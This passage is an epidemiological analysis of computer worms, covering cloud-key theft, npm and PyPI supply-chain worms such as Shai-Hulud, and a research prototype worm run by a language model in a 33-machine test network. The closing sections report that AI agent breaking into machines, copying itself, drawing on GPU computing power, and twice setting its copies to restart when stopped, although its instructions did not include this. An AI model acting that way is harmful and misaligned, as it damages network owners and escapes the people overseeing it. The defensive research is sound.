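Some cloud worms also stop rivals from evicting them, as later versions of Mirai did. Aviatrix describes a 2025 botnet that removed competitors' containers and then shut off access to the Docker controls it had used to get in. The machines stayed infected but became immune to other strains that use the same route.

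### How soon attackers arrive

Decoy servers give the best measure of how quickly an exposed server comes under attack. The security company Aqua ran misconfigured Docker servers as decoys for six months, and attackers hit half of them within 56 minutes of set-up, according to E Hacking News' *50% of Misconfigured Containers Hit by Botnets in an Hour*. Bots took five hours on average, and at most 24, to scan a new decoy. Unit 42 left a decoy Docker server open for 50 days and recorded 33 types of attack and 850 attacks in total, about one every 90 minutes.

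Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) used data from more than 200,000 real cloud accounts instead of decoys. New clusters faced their first attack attempt within 18 minutes on Microsoft's cloud and 28 minutes on Amazon's, though a well-configured cluster would have withstood these attempts. ELLIO's *What Gets Deployed via Exposed Docker APIs* reports that more than 1,000 addresses a day scan for open Docker servers, but only a fraction go further.

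If an open server is typically infected within five hours and stays infected for 40 days, then more than 99% of open servers are infected at any moment. The 40-day figure is based on very few cases, but even if infections lasted only four days, about 95% would be infected. With so many servers already infected, a new worm can grow quickly only by taking servers from other worms, as PCPJack did, or by exploiting a new flaw, as PCPcat did.

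### How soon anyone tries a leaked key

Experiments with decoy keys mostly measure what happens to keys left in public. In 2026 Codatus, a start-up developing a tool to monitor code repositories, put one Amazon key in each of 75 private repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It made 15 of the repositories public for each of five durations, from one minute to twelve hours, and logged every use of the keys. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports that the earliest use came after six minutes.

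Outsiders used the keys 139 times, but 126 of those came from a single operation that just checked whether the keys still worked. Only one visitor did more, using keys from two repositories to list the machines and databases in the account. If an account counts as infected only when somebody uses its key for more than a check, at most two of the 75 accounts were infected. Making the repository private again did not end the exposure, since 38 of the uses came afterwards.

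The SANS Internet Storm Center ran a similar test. Keys posted on GitHub drew attempts to use them within minutes, while keys posted elsewhere drew none for days. Almost all the attempts on the GitHub keys came from one company. Both experiments suggest that the time to first use reflects the activity of automated scanners, some harmless, more than that of criminals.

Keys stolen by a worm may be used later than publicly exposed ones, because only the operator has them and doesn't have to race other thieves. Cado's decoy keys went unused for as long as it watched them. GitHub reported Codatus's publicly exposed keys to Amazon, which removed their dangerous permissions within 4.5 to 9 hours, but nobody sends such a report when a worm copies a key from a private server.

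### How long a stolen key works

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how fast owners revoke exposed keys. It reports a search of about 10 million websites for keys that developers had published by accident, which found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for twelve months on average.

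They then emailed the owners and checked every day for two weeks, and once more after 172 days. Within two weeks the number of keys on the pages had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page but left it valid. Owners of Amazon keys revoked 55% of them.

After 172 days, 660 of the keys (56%) still worked. In the first two weeks, owners revoked keys at about 2.2% a day, which would give a mean lifetime of 46 days if it continued. The rate then fell to about 0.17% a day, which would give a mean of 19 months. Most owners who respond to a warning do so quickly. A victim who never learns of the theft gets no warning, so the slower rate is probably closer to the real rate for keys that worms steal.

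GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern over a longer period for working keys the company had found in public code.

| Year GitGuardian found the key | Still valid in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |

Nearly a quarter of the newest group had already stopped working, and the share was only 13 percentage points higher in the group found three years earlier. This implies that the share still working falls by about 6% a year, assuming that owners in 2022 behaved like those in 2025. GitGuardian attributes the slow decline to teams' fear that replacing a key will break a working system. Old keys also seem to be becoming more common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* finds that the share of users with keys more than three years old has risen steadily at both Amazon and Google.

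### Why rebuilding the server is not enough

Rebuilding an infected server removes the worm but doesn't revoke the stolen key. Whoever holds the key can get back in through the account and infect the new server, even if the owner has fixed the vulnerability the worm first used. The account then acts as a reservoir, like an infected USB drive in a drawer.

In the USB case, cleaning a computer sooner reduces the number of drives it contaminates, because it contaminates them one at a time. But TeamTNT's worm uploaded the keys as soon as it ran, so cleaning the server sooner did not reduce the number of keys stolen.

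In an invented example, an infected server infects 0.8 other servers before its owner rebuilds it, and attackers steal and use a cloud key from one in five infected servers. They infect one server every 50 days through each compromised account, and the key works for 300 days on average, so each account leads to six infected servers. Accounts do not infect each other. The two-class formula gives these values.

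| | Servers per server | Accounts per server | Servers per account | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.57 |
| Servers rebuilt ten times faster | 0.08 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.14 |
| Keys revoked ten times faster | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.93 |

Even very fast rebuilding leaves R0 above 1, because the round-trip factor through the accounts is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The real numbers may be much less favourable to the attackers. If only 3% of servers yielded a usable key, each stolen account would have to lead to more than 33 infected servers to keep that factor above 1. That could happen with a large company's account, but none of the published reports on TeamTNT, TeamPCP or PCPJack documents a worm spreading from a server to a cloud account and back to a server by itself.

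Owners can break the loop by removing the worm from the server or replacing the stolen key, but if they replace the key first, the worm may copy the new one.

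## Worms that move between developers' machines and software registries

In March 2026, TeamPCP turned to software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own programs. A registry is a public store of packages. The largest include npm, which GitHub runs for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A package's maintainer needs a publishing key to release a new version.

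Developers' computers and build servers download packages all day. A build server automatically assembles and tests a program when its code changes. Build servers often hold publishing keys because they also release the finished software.

A worm can exploit this arrangement in a loop. When someone installs a poisoned package, the malware in it runs on their machine and looks for publishing keys. It uses any keys it finds to release poisoned versions of the packages they control, which other people then install.

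### The loop as a matrix

A package can serve as a host in the model, as a cloud account can, even though it is not a machine. It is infected for as long as people can download a poisoned version. The matrix below uses invented numbers.

| | From one poisoned package | From one developer's machine | From one build server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages poisoned | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Developers' machines infected | 4 | 0 | 0 |
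| Build servers infected | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Packages don't infect each other directly, and neither do machines, but infection can get from every class to every other through a package. One poisoned package leads to 4 × 0.05 + 12 × 0.15 = 2 new ones, and R0 is the square root of that, about 1.41. Build servers account for 1.8 of those 2 packages. If they held no publishing keys, R0 would fall to about 0.45.

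If no infected machine could publish anything, the package would be a one-way bridge to the machines, and the top row would be all zeros. The package would still infect 16 machines, but R0 would be zero.

In November 2025, an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed a poisoned package, and the malware in it copied the keys on the engineer's laptop. None of the keys allowed publishing to npm, and the company also required a second login step for publishing, so the malware did not infect any of its packages. The attackers still used the engineer's GitHub account to copy the company's code and, 17 hours later, to vandalise 16 of its code repositories. This damage was serious, but it does not add to R0 because it caused no new infections.

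### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

Shai-Hulud was the first worm to use this loop on a large scale. ReversingLabs dates the earliest known poisoned package to 17:58 UTC on September 14, 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company learned of the worm that day, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. The 500 are probably versions rather than packages, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions.

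GitHub's two measures acted on different parts of the matrix. Removing poisoned packages stopped them from infecting more machines, while the upload block stopped infected machines from poisoning more packages. Such a block works only until somebody changes the malware enough to get past it.

A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared on November 24. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 poisoned packages in 1,092 versions and data stolen from at least 500 GitHub users. The worm could poison up to 100 packages with one key and didn't need a control server to do it, so defenders had no address to take over and the worm had no bottleneck like Mirai's loader. Datadog saw the last new poisoned package at 18:00 UTC that day and suspects that npm had intervened.

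The attackers infected the first packages by exploiting flaws in how projects such as AsyncAPI and PostHog ran their build servers. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* shows that the worm then spread from the registry to a machine at Postman, a maker of developer tools, and from there back to the registry.

| Time (UTC, November 24) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:04 | Attackers compromise AsyncAPI packages |
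| 05:00 | A Postman build server installs them, and the worm finds a publishing key |
| By 05:15 | The worm has released three poisoned versions of each of 17 Postman packages |
| 08:05 | Staff report the unusual releases |
| 08:32 | Postman revokes the key |
| 10:11 | Postman has identified all 17 packages and removed 13 |
| 15:56 | npm removes the other four |

The worm took about five hours to spread from one company's packages to another's, and nearly all of that time passed before a build started. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but by this timeline the last four packages were available for nearly eleven. Postman could not delete them because other public packages depended on them, so packages with a ready route to further victims stayed online longer.

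One of the Postman packages infected more machines than any other package in the outbreak, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). Together with one AsyncAPI package, it caused over 60% of infections. The infections are unusually well documented because the worm posted the stolen data in a public GitHub repository each time it ran. From these repositories, Wiz estimates that 23% of infections were on developers' machines and most of the rest were on build servers.

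Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* later counted more than 12,000 infected machines. If the two leading packages accounted for 60% of that total, they infected about 3,600 machines each, and the others averaged about six. A model that treats all packages as one host class would miss this difference, which depends mainly on how many people install each package.

The machines also differed greatly in how much they spread the worm. At most 1,092 of them can have published one of the known poisoned versions, so at least nine in ten did not pass the worm on. This is consistent with most machines having no usable publishing key.

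The totals can't be used to estimate R0, for the same reason that Stuxnet's finished infection trees can't. Dividing one total by the other gives about 15 machines per package and 1/15 of a package per machine, and these always multiply to 1, however fast the worm spread. Early records of which machine published each poisoned version would be more useful, but Postman's timeline covers only 17 packages.

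### Trivy, CanisterWorm and LiteLLM

In March 2026 the attackers did more of the work themselves, beginning with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run on their build servers. Slashdot's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Spreads, Triggers Self-Spreading CanisterWorm Across 47 npm Packages* quotes Trivy's maintainer as saying that an attacker used a compromised credential on March 19. *CanisterWorm* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the attackers put a key-stealing program into Trivy, collected npm keys from the build servers that ran it, and used those keys to publish poisoned packages.

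Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, reports detecting those packages at 20:45 UTC on March 20. According to daily.dev's summary of that analysis, someone had to start the worm by hand at first. Within hours, a new version was finding npm keys and republishing itself in every package those keys gave access to.

| Date | Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
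| March 19 | Poison Trivy | Attackers |
| March 19–20 | Steal keys from build servers running Trivy | Program |
| March 20 | Publish the first CanisterWorm packages on npm | Attackers |
| Within hours | Publish further npm packages | Program |
| March 24 | Publish poisoned LiteLLM on PyPI | Attackers |

Only the program's own publishing on npm counts as self-sustained spread. The packages that the attackers published are seeds, even though the keys they used came from infected machines.

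Eriksen's list totals 47 packages, all on npm, while other reports give 66 or more. Eriksen compiled the list while the outbreak was still going on, so a later count could well be higher without either being wrong. Neither total separates the packages that the attackers poisoned directly from those that the worm poisoned, so neither can be used to estimate R0.

The attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that connects software to language models, was a separate branch. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the poisoned versions of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, to a key exposed through Trivy. Their malware stole keys and sent them away, but the report does not describe it publishing other packages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) found that the LiteLLM malware could spread into Kubernetes clusters. It could therefore pass from the package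 to machines and on to a cluster, but there is no evidence that it could spread from there to another package.

Malware that spreads only from a registry to the machines that download from it can still reach many of them when the package is popular. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads of the two poisoned versions in 46 minutes. The number of infected machines would be lower, because a build server may download the same version many times. The 46-minute figure is also in doubt. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that the first upload was at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked the package about three hours later. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, after a 46-minute window starting at the first upload would have closed. At the same download rate, three hours would mean about 180,000 downloads.

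### Did Mini Shai-Hulud cross registries by itself?

The next worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, is said to cross several registries with no one operating it. According to dyb's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the name dates from April 2026, when TeamPCP attacked packages from the software company SAP. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) attributes an earlier attack on PyTorch Lightning, a PyPI package, to the same worm.

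The main outbreak was on May 11, 2026. It began with packages from TanStack, a set of popular web-development tools. Ten poisoned versions of these packages appeared within six minutes (daily.dev's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*). Counts of the outbreak agree fairly well when versions and packages are counted separately. Dyb cites 373 malicious versions under 169 npm names as of May 12. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* gives over 400 versions of 172 packages, all within five hours. In mid-June the security firm NCC Group put the campaign at about 404 versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages (Salivio, 2026, in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns*). If Hackread's figure is right, nearly all the known poisoned versions appeared within five hours.

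The evidence for automatic spread within npm is good. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* describes malware that searches for npm keys that skip the second login step, then uses them to infect the same maintainer's other packages.

The evidence for automatic spread between registries is much weaker. Only two of the 170-odd packages were on PyPI, and the self-spreading step that Expel describes uses npm keys. Unit 42 found that a worm of this type also steals keys for PyPI and for RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. But a worm that steals a PyPI key doesn't necessarily publish with it, and in the LiteLLM case attackers did the publishing by hand. A program may have poisoned the two PyPI packages, but these findings don't establish that. In a matrix with a separate class for each registry's packages, the entries for spread within npm would be positive and those for spread between npm and PyPI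 would be unknown.

Dyb writes that after the attackers got onto one build server, "the ecosystem's own machinery did the propagation from there." That may be true of npm on May 11, but not of the whole campaign, which started again in April and May with different packages. By June, according to NCC Group, the worm was a publicly available tool for multiple attackers, so more of its outbreaks could now start from unrelated initial infections.

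Mini Shai-Hulud also got around one of the main defences. After the first Shai-Hulud, GitHub urged maintainers to adopt trusted publishing, in which a build server receives a short-lived key for each release instead of storing a permanent one. This leaves nothing useful on a developer's laptop. But malware running on the build server can obtain a short-lived key and publish with it at once, and the release carries valid proof that it came from the project's official build. The build-server column of the matrix therefore depends on whether the key works at the moment of infection, and a lifetime of a few minutes may be enough.

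### ChainDrop and later waves

ChainDrop started the same way in August 2026. Attackers took over the release process of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week, and published a poisoned version through trusted publishing. When the worm found an npm key on an infected machine, it released poisoned versions of the packages under development there. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) also gives more than 400 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day and based on research by the security firm Aikido, has a much higher number in its title. That number could be a partial count of releases rather than packages.

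Smaller attacks followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package published on August 28, all with valid proof of origin. In early September, known Shai-Hulud malware returned in four npm releases after 111 days (Woollacott, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, 2026). A gap that long suggests that someone seeded the malware again, though malware left in a forgotten copy could also explain it.

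*Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a worm appeared on npm and PyPI together at the end of September, in an attack involving MemTensor. This looks more like crossing between registries, but an attacker with credentials for both could produce the same result. By October, Trent (2026) was calling such worms ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

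### Exposure time

Registries can remove an infected host for everyone at once, which nobody can do with USB drives or home cameras. How much this helps depends on how quickly they act.

Suppose the package in the invented matrix infected its 16 machines over eight hours, at two an hour. Each machine poisons 0.125 packages on average, so each poisoned package leads to 0.25 new ones per hour. If the registry deletes every package four hours after its release, each poisoned package leads to one other. If it deletes them sooner, the outbreak shrinks. PostHog's poisoned packages were available for a little over five hours (ilert's *Postmortem Library*).

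In practice, a registry may fail to recognise the worm at first and later delete all the poisoned packages at once. Until it does, the expected number of poisoned packages T hours after the first one grows as $e^{0.25T}$. The table compares this with a one-way bridge, where the first package infects two machines an hour and the worm spreads no further.

| Hours before deletion | Machines infected, one-way bridge | Machines infected, loop | Packages poisoned, loop |
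|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 51 | 7 |
| 12 | 24 | 153 | 20 |
| 24 | 48 | 3,200 | 400 |

Waiting 24 hours instead of 12 doubles the damage from a one-way bridge but multiplies the damage from a loop by about twenty. The calculation assumes that machines publish as soon as they catch the worm and that new packages and machines never run short. It also shows why a constant removal rate fits registries badly, since they remove nothing for hours and then nearly everything at once.

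Checking for false alarms limits how quickly a registry can act. GitHub says npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and that a person confirms each detection before the company acts, because wrongly flagging even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

The alternative is to delay installation. Since July 2026, GitHub's tool for updating packages has waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes (GitHub). A project that waits three days is safe from any package that npm deletes within that time. The delay only helps if somebody notices the malware before it ends, and Integrity360 reports that researchers found the LiteLLM compromise only because a mistake in the malware crashed their system.

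### Copies and keys that outlast the package

Deleting a package from the registry doesn't delete the copies that people have already installed. On November 24, 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0 created over 25,000 repositories of stolen data. It then created another 100 to 200 a day for a month, though these figures measure runs of the malware, not newly infected machines.

Wiz traced over 90% of this tail to an AsyncAPI extension for code editors from a different registry, OpenVSX. OpenVSX had withdrawn the malicious version on November 26 and restored the previous one. Editors install an update only if its version number is higher, so they kept the malicious copy. On December 24 AsyncAPI published a clean version with a higher number, and within five days the tail had almost disappeared. About 5% of the tail came from companies' private copies of npm packages, which npm could not delete.

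Some victims also keep reinfecting themselves. The incident-response firm Sygnia has worked with companies that used their own poisoned packages internally, so restoring a rebuilt system could bring the worm back (IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026)).

Stolen keys take even longer to deal with, because their owners usually have to revoke them one at a time. About a week after the November outbreak, more than 60% of the leaked npm keys still worked. By December 28, less than 10% of the npm keys and less than 5% of the GitHub keys did. That implies a mean lifetime of about two weeks for an npm key, compared with hours for a poisoned package. Wiz credits both platforms and owners with revoking these keys quickly. Only about half of the leaked cloud keys had been revoked by December 28, and hundreds of long-lived ones still worked.

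A thief can use such a key long after the worm has stopped. On December 25, 2025, the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported that thieves had stolen $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. Wiz had found the company's publishing credentials for the extension among the data leaked in November, and Trust Wallet concluded that the two incidents were probably related.

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save stolen keys and start a new campaign weeks or months later. The keys are therefore a reservoir. Because a person decides when to use them, the resulting infections are new seeds, and a constant transmission rate cannot predict when they will appear.

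GitHub's other changes in 2026 are meant to make keys and packages less useful to a worm. Under staged publishing, which is optional for maintainers, a key can only submit a release, and a person must approve it with a second login step. If every maintainer used it, the top row of the matrix would be close to zero. Version 12 of npm stops packages from running code during installation unless the user approves it, which was how both Shai-Hulud worms started. This would not have stopped the worm that Antipov describes from that September, which started only when someone ran the package's code in the ordinary way.

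## An AI-driven worm in a test network of mixed machines

The worms in the earlier sections carried a fixed set of ways to break in, so owners could protect a machine by patching a known flaw or changing a factory password. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a language model to look for a way into each machine it encounters. The language model needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which most machines lack, so infected machines with a GPU run it for those without one. None of the earlier worms linked host classes in this way, and the standard model of multi-host spread does not account for such a link.

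### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The team, mostly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network. Twenty were ordinary Linux servers and workstations, five were Linux machines designated as having a GPU, and four ran Windows. The other four stood in for a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. The team planted at least one weakness in every machine, such as an unpatched flaw or a reused password.

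The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each. Every run began with a single copy on one attacker machine, and nobody guided it after that. Its language model was a 2025 release that anyone can download and that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so no AI company could have refused the worm's requests or shut off the model.

By the end of a run, an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines (62%) had working copies of the worm. The chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh. The worm spread slowly for a worm: Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half of a small network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model, whereas Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first twenty hours.

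The worm took over an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network. The best-known figure, 73.8%, comes from dividing those 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm found. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported it as nearly three-quarters of the machines.

The worm found the planted weakness in 82% of attempts, gained full control in 44%, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had gained control. The 44% seems to be a share of the attempts that had already found the weakness, because the published counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Multiplying the three rates gives about one new copy for every three attempts. Most failures to gain control came from errors in the code the model wrote, so a better model would probably succeed more often.

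### Success by kind of machine

Adding up the published counts for individual machines gives a success rate for each host class. The last column shows how many of the machines the worm had taken over, on average, by the end of a run. It leaves out ten runs for one GPU machine because a set-up mistake had made that machine impossible to exploit.

| Host class | Machines | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Machines taken over |
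|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, no GPU | 20 | 657 | 200 | 30% | 67% |
| Linux, GPU | 5 | 108 | 56 | 52% | 86% |
| Windows | 4 | 140 | 31 | 22% | 52% |
| Household and industrial devices | 4 | 91 | 50 | 55% | 83% |

Windows machines were the hardest to take over. Guan and colleagues suggest that most of what the model had learned about running Windows assumes a user clicking on a screen, whereas the worm had to work through typed commands. Per attempt, the worm succeeded about 2.5 times as often against the easiest class as against Windows. By the end of a run that ratio was only about 1.7, because the copies kept retrying machines they had failed to take over.

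These rates describe 33 particular machines and may not hold for Windows computers or cameras in general. Among the twenty Linux machines without a GPU, the worm took over one machine in all 15 attempts and another in only one of 54. The planted weakness evidently mattered more than the kind of machine, so these machines don't strictly form a single host class.

A matrix entry also depends on how often infected machines reach susceptible ones, which the rates don't measure. Every machine in the test could reach every other, but most company networks have some internal barriers, so contact there would be rarer.

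Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published information about those flaws, the worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Mirai could infect a new kind of router only after somebody released a new version of the malware. A worm that can read about new flaws could enlarge its susceptible population week by week, so a constant transmission rate would be a poor assumption over a long outbreak.

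### Infected machines that need other infected machines

A camera infected with this worm can attack only while an infected GPU machine is answering its queries. If defenders removed every infected GPU machine, all the other infected machines would immediately stop spreading the worm. They would still be infected, though, and could start again if the worm found another GPU.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because queries move to another GPU machine when one goes down. This is true when the worm loses one GPU machine among several. They also write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, which can't be right if the subset includes every GPU machine that answers its queries. *The New York Times*, in an article republished by The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026),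 reports that the worm cannot operate without finding a more powerful machine.

The worm's copies also share any password they find. For five of the 33 machines, the intended way in was a password taken from another machine, so a machine's chance of infection depends on which machines the worm has already infected.

Both kinds of dependence violate the assumption that infected machines act independently early in an outbreak. The dependence on GPUs matters more for whether the worm can sustain itself, because it can create a threshold that an ordinary R0 would not reflect.

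### A worked threshold

Suppose each copy of an invented worm infects one new machine every five days when it gets all the computing time it needs, and machines stay infected for 20 days on average. If access to GPUs never limited its spread, R0 would be 20/5 = 4.

Now suppose that an infected GPU machine can do the reasoning for only four copies, including its own. (The GPUs in the Toronto test could each handle between three and six requests at a time.) Once there are more than four copies per GPU machine, some have to wait, and extra copies no longer add infections. Each GPU machine then supports 4 × 20/5 = 16 new infections before its removal, whichever machines carry out the attacks. If a share q of newly infected machines have a GPU, the worm can sustain itself only if

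$$4 \times \frac{20}{5} \times q > 1$$

so q must exceed 1/16, or 6.25%.

| Share of new infections with a GPU | New GPU machines per infected GPU machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | Dies out |
| 10% | 1.6 | Grows |
| 10%, other machines cleaned twice as fast | 1.6 | Grows at the same rate |
| 10%, GPU machines cleaned twice as fast | 0.8 | Dies out |

Cleaning ordinary machines faster reduces the number infected at any one time but doesn't slow the worm's growth, because plenty of copies are still waiting for computing time. Cleaning GPU machines faster stops the worm, even though they make up only a tenth of the machines it infects.

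The worm in the first row would spread at first but eventually die out. If it began on ten GPU machines, each would have spare capacity, and the number of infected machines would initially grow as if R0 were 4. On average, that number would rise for about six weeks, to around 90, before the shortage of GPUs made it shrink. Anyone who estimated R0 from the first week would wrongly conclude that the worm could last.

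In a separate test, Guan and colleagues found that copying the worm to a GPU machine produced a working source of reasoning in 68.8% of attempts. At that rate, more than 9.1% of newly infected machines would need to have a GPU, instead of more than 6.25%.

In the test network, 15% of the machines were designated as having a GPU, which would put the invented worm well above either threshold. That share varies much more across real networks. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for the model. Many are presumably concentrated in data centres, so a worm could find hundreds in a research cluster but might find none in a dentist's office.

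An attacker could get around the threshold by supplying computing power from outside. A fixed supply would limit the worm to linear growth, as a bottleneck at Mirai's loader would. Stolen access to commercial AI services might provide more power. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using such access, but expect that a future worm could use it.

The example supports a recommendation by The Hacker News (2026) to separate GPU machines strictly from the rest of the network. On a network without internal barriers, one captured AI server could do the reasoning for every infected device. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Goldman that defenders have an advantage because such a worm must move large model files, which creates unusual traffic. Only copies that go to GPU machines need those files, so detecting the traffic would remove the worm from the GPU machines it depends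 on. O'Reilly expects the advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

### A shared pool in place of captured GPUs

The 15 runs did not test this threshold, because the worm never depended on GPUs it had captured. The team had only 30 GPUs and ran all the experiments in parallel, so it put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the test network. The pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run. When the worm took over a GPU-designated machine, it launched extra copies there but gained no computing power.

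Each infected machine passed its queries to the machine that had infected it, and so on up the chain to the attacker machine, which sent them to the pool. All the copies therefore relied on the attacker machine throughout. The worm may well be able to switch to another captured GPU machine when one fails, but these runs provide no evidence that it can.

The separate test used real GPUs and measured only copying, since the worm already had the administrator passwords. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm installed itself on a GPU machine, got the language model running there and started a copy that used the model. Ordinary copying, without the model, succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts on the same machines. When installing the model failed, the worm could still use the machine as an ordinary host. In the worked example's terms, nearly a third of the attempts on GPU machines added no reasoning capacity.

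Combining the two experiments shows roughly whether the pool gave the worm more computing power than it could have captured. The worm took over an average of 3.7 GPU-designated machines per run. If 68.8% of those had run the model, the worm would have had 2.6 working GPUs by the end of the week, enough for between 8 and 15 simultaneous requests. The pool's limit of ten is therefore reasonable for the end of a run. But a worm that started with one GPU could have handled only three to six simultaneous requests in the early days, and Guan and colleagues accept that it might have spread more slowly than theirs did.

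### Straight-line growth and no removals

The average number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line, then levelled off as the worm ran out of easy targets. It infected half the network in five days, or about 3.3 machines a day. That is more than one new infection per copy per day with three copies running, but only 0.2 with sixteen, so these results give no single transmission rate to use in a next-generation matrix.

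If each copy had spread at a constant rate, independently of the others, growth would have sped up as copies multiplied. The pool may have prevented this once more than ten copies were competing for it. The network was also small, and the copies divided the targets among themselves so that no two attacked the same machine at once. Each of these three factors would flatten the curve, and the published averages don't show how much each contributed. The straight-line growth in this network of 33 machines is therefore weak evidence about how the worm would spread through 33,000.

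Nobody was defending or cleaning the machines, so the runs give no removal rates and R0 cannot be calculated. Averaging infections per machine over the finished trees doesn't estimate it either. As with Stuxnet, the result (20.4 infections from 21.4 machines, or 0.95) only reflects the fact that a tree always has one fewer infection than machines.

The trees could still show which classes infected which. Guan and colleagues publish a tree for each run with every machine labelled, so it should be possible to sort about 300 infections by the classes of the infecting and infected machines. Stuxnet's published diagram doesn't allow that. But the counts would mostly reflect how easily each class catches the worm. The copies on printers and servers sent their queries to the same pool, so differences in how well they spread the worm would not reflect the hardware they ran on.

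One run that the team excluded from its results accidentally included a clean-up. Somebody had left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's code. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the team shut down every copy except one it had overlooked, which started a second wave. The passwords still worked, much as a stolen cloud key does after its owner rebuilds a server, and the worm evidently still had access to computing power. Cutting off the GPUs during the clean-up would have made the test more informative, because it could have stopped the overlooked copy from spreading.

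The worm might also be harder to remove than its design suggests. In two cases, it set a copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it, although its instructions didn't include this. A reboot clears Mirai from a camera, but it might not have cleared those copies.

### Objections and replies

Outside experts mostly objected to the test network. O'Reilly told Goldman that AI-driven spread is a real and growing capability, but that the worm had attacked intentionally vulnerable targets. Companies have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that could dramatically change the outcome. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, made a similar point in The Star about the gap between the laboratory and the real world, and added that AI systems are clumsy and do odd things that can set off defences. The published counts give this some support, since an average run included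 about 44 failed attempts to take over a machine, and someone monitoring the network could have noticed any of them.

Guan and colleagues concede most of this in their paper. They call the density of vulnerable machines artificial and say that the runs don't measure whether the worm could find a few weak targets among many hardened ones, or survive in a monitored network. On their website, they describe the lack of internal barriers as a worst case and say that even basic separation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They also note that they gave the worm no means of hiding. Unlike the missing defences, which favoured the worm, this omission made the test less favourable to it, because a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

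They maintain that these limits apply only to the prototype. Their central claim is that reasoning, copying and stolen computing power combine into a self-sustaining process. The 15 runs are good evidence that a small, free model can break into many kinds of machine and copy itself to them without help. The evidence that it could run on stolen computing power is much weaker, because it comes from 32 attempts that began with the passwords already known. Nobody removed any copies during the week of testing, so the results cannot show that the worm would survive if copies were removed.

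Other experts were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because models anyone can download are now good enough to drive a worm. Mythos is an Anthropic model to which the company had restricted access because of its hacking ability. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but did not work on the project, called it a "wake-up call" in an interview for Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026).

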